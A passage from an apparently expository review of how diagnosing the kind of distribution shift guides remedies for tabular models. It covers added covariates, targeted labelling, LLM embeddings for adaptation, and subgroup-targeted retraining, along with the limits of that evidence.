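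Some evidence from both natural and constructed shifts supports adding **new covariates**. Liu and colleagues found that conditional shift between California and Puerto Rico was concentrated among college-educated people in jobs such as management and education. They guessed that language mattered and added English proficiency to the data, which cut the drop in performance from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same variable made no significant difference in South Dakota. A large conditional term can justify looking for a missing variable, but it doesn't show which variable is missing.

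**New labels** can help more if researchers choose whom to label. When Liu and colleagues added 250 people from Puerto Rico to the training data, choosing them from the group with the greatest conditional shift helped more than choosing them at random. A small sample may be enough if the model has a good starting point. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote out each row of a table as text and had a language model turn it into numbers. Across 7,650 pairs of populations, using these numbers alone gave inconsistent gains, but the resulting models adapted well with as few as 32 labelled people from the target population.

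Retraining on everyone can harm groups for whom the old model worked. In the insurance study, Singh and colleagues also tried an update limited to the subgroup and variables that SHIFT had identified. Its overall AUC was 74.8, compared with 73.0 for full retraining, although the confidence intervals overlap. In one group, the AUC was 66.4 with the targeted update and 41.8 with full retraining, but they picked that group because full retraining had harmed it, so the comparison favours the targeted update.

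These experiments mostly show that a remedy chosen from a diagnosis worked. They do not show that it was the best remedy, because Cai and colleagues did not report reweighting the West Virginia data or adding a covariate to the sample of young people. A stricter test would try every remedy on every kind of shift. The closest evidence comes from two failures. Adversarial training reduced the covariate parts for satellite images while the conditional part grew, and reweighting the synthetic panels left at least half of their error.
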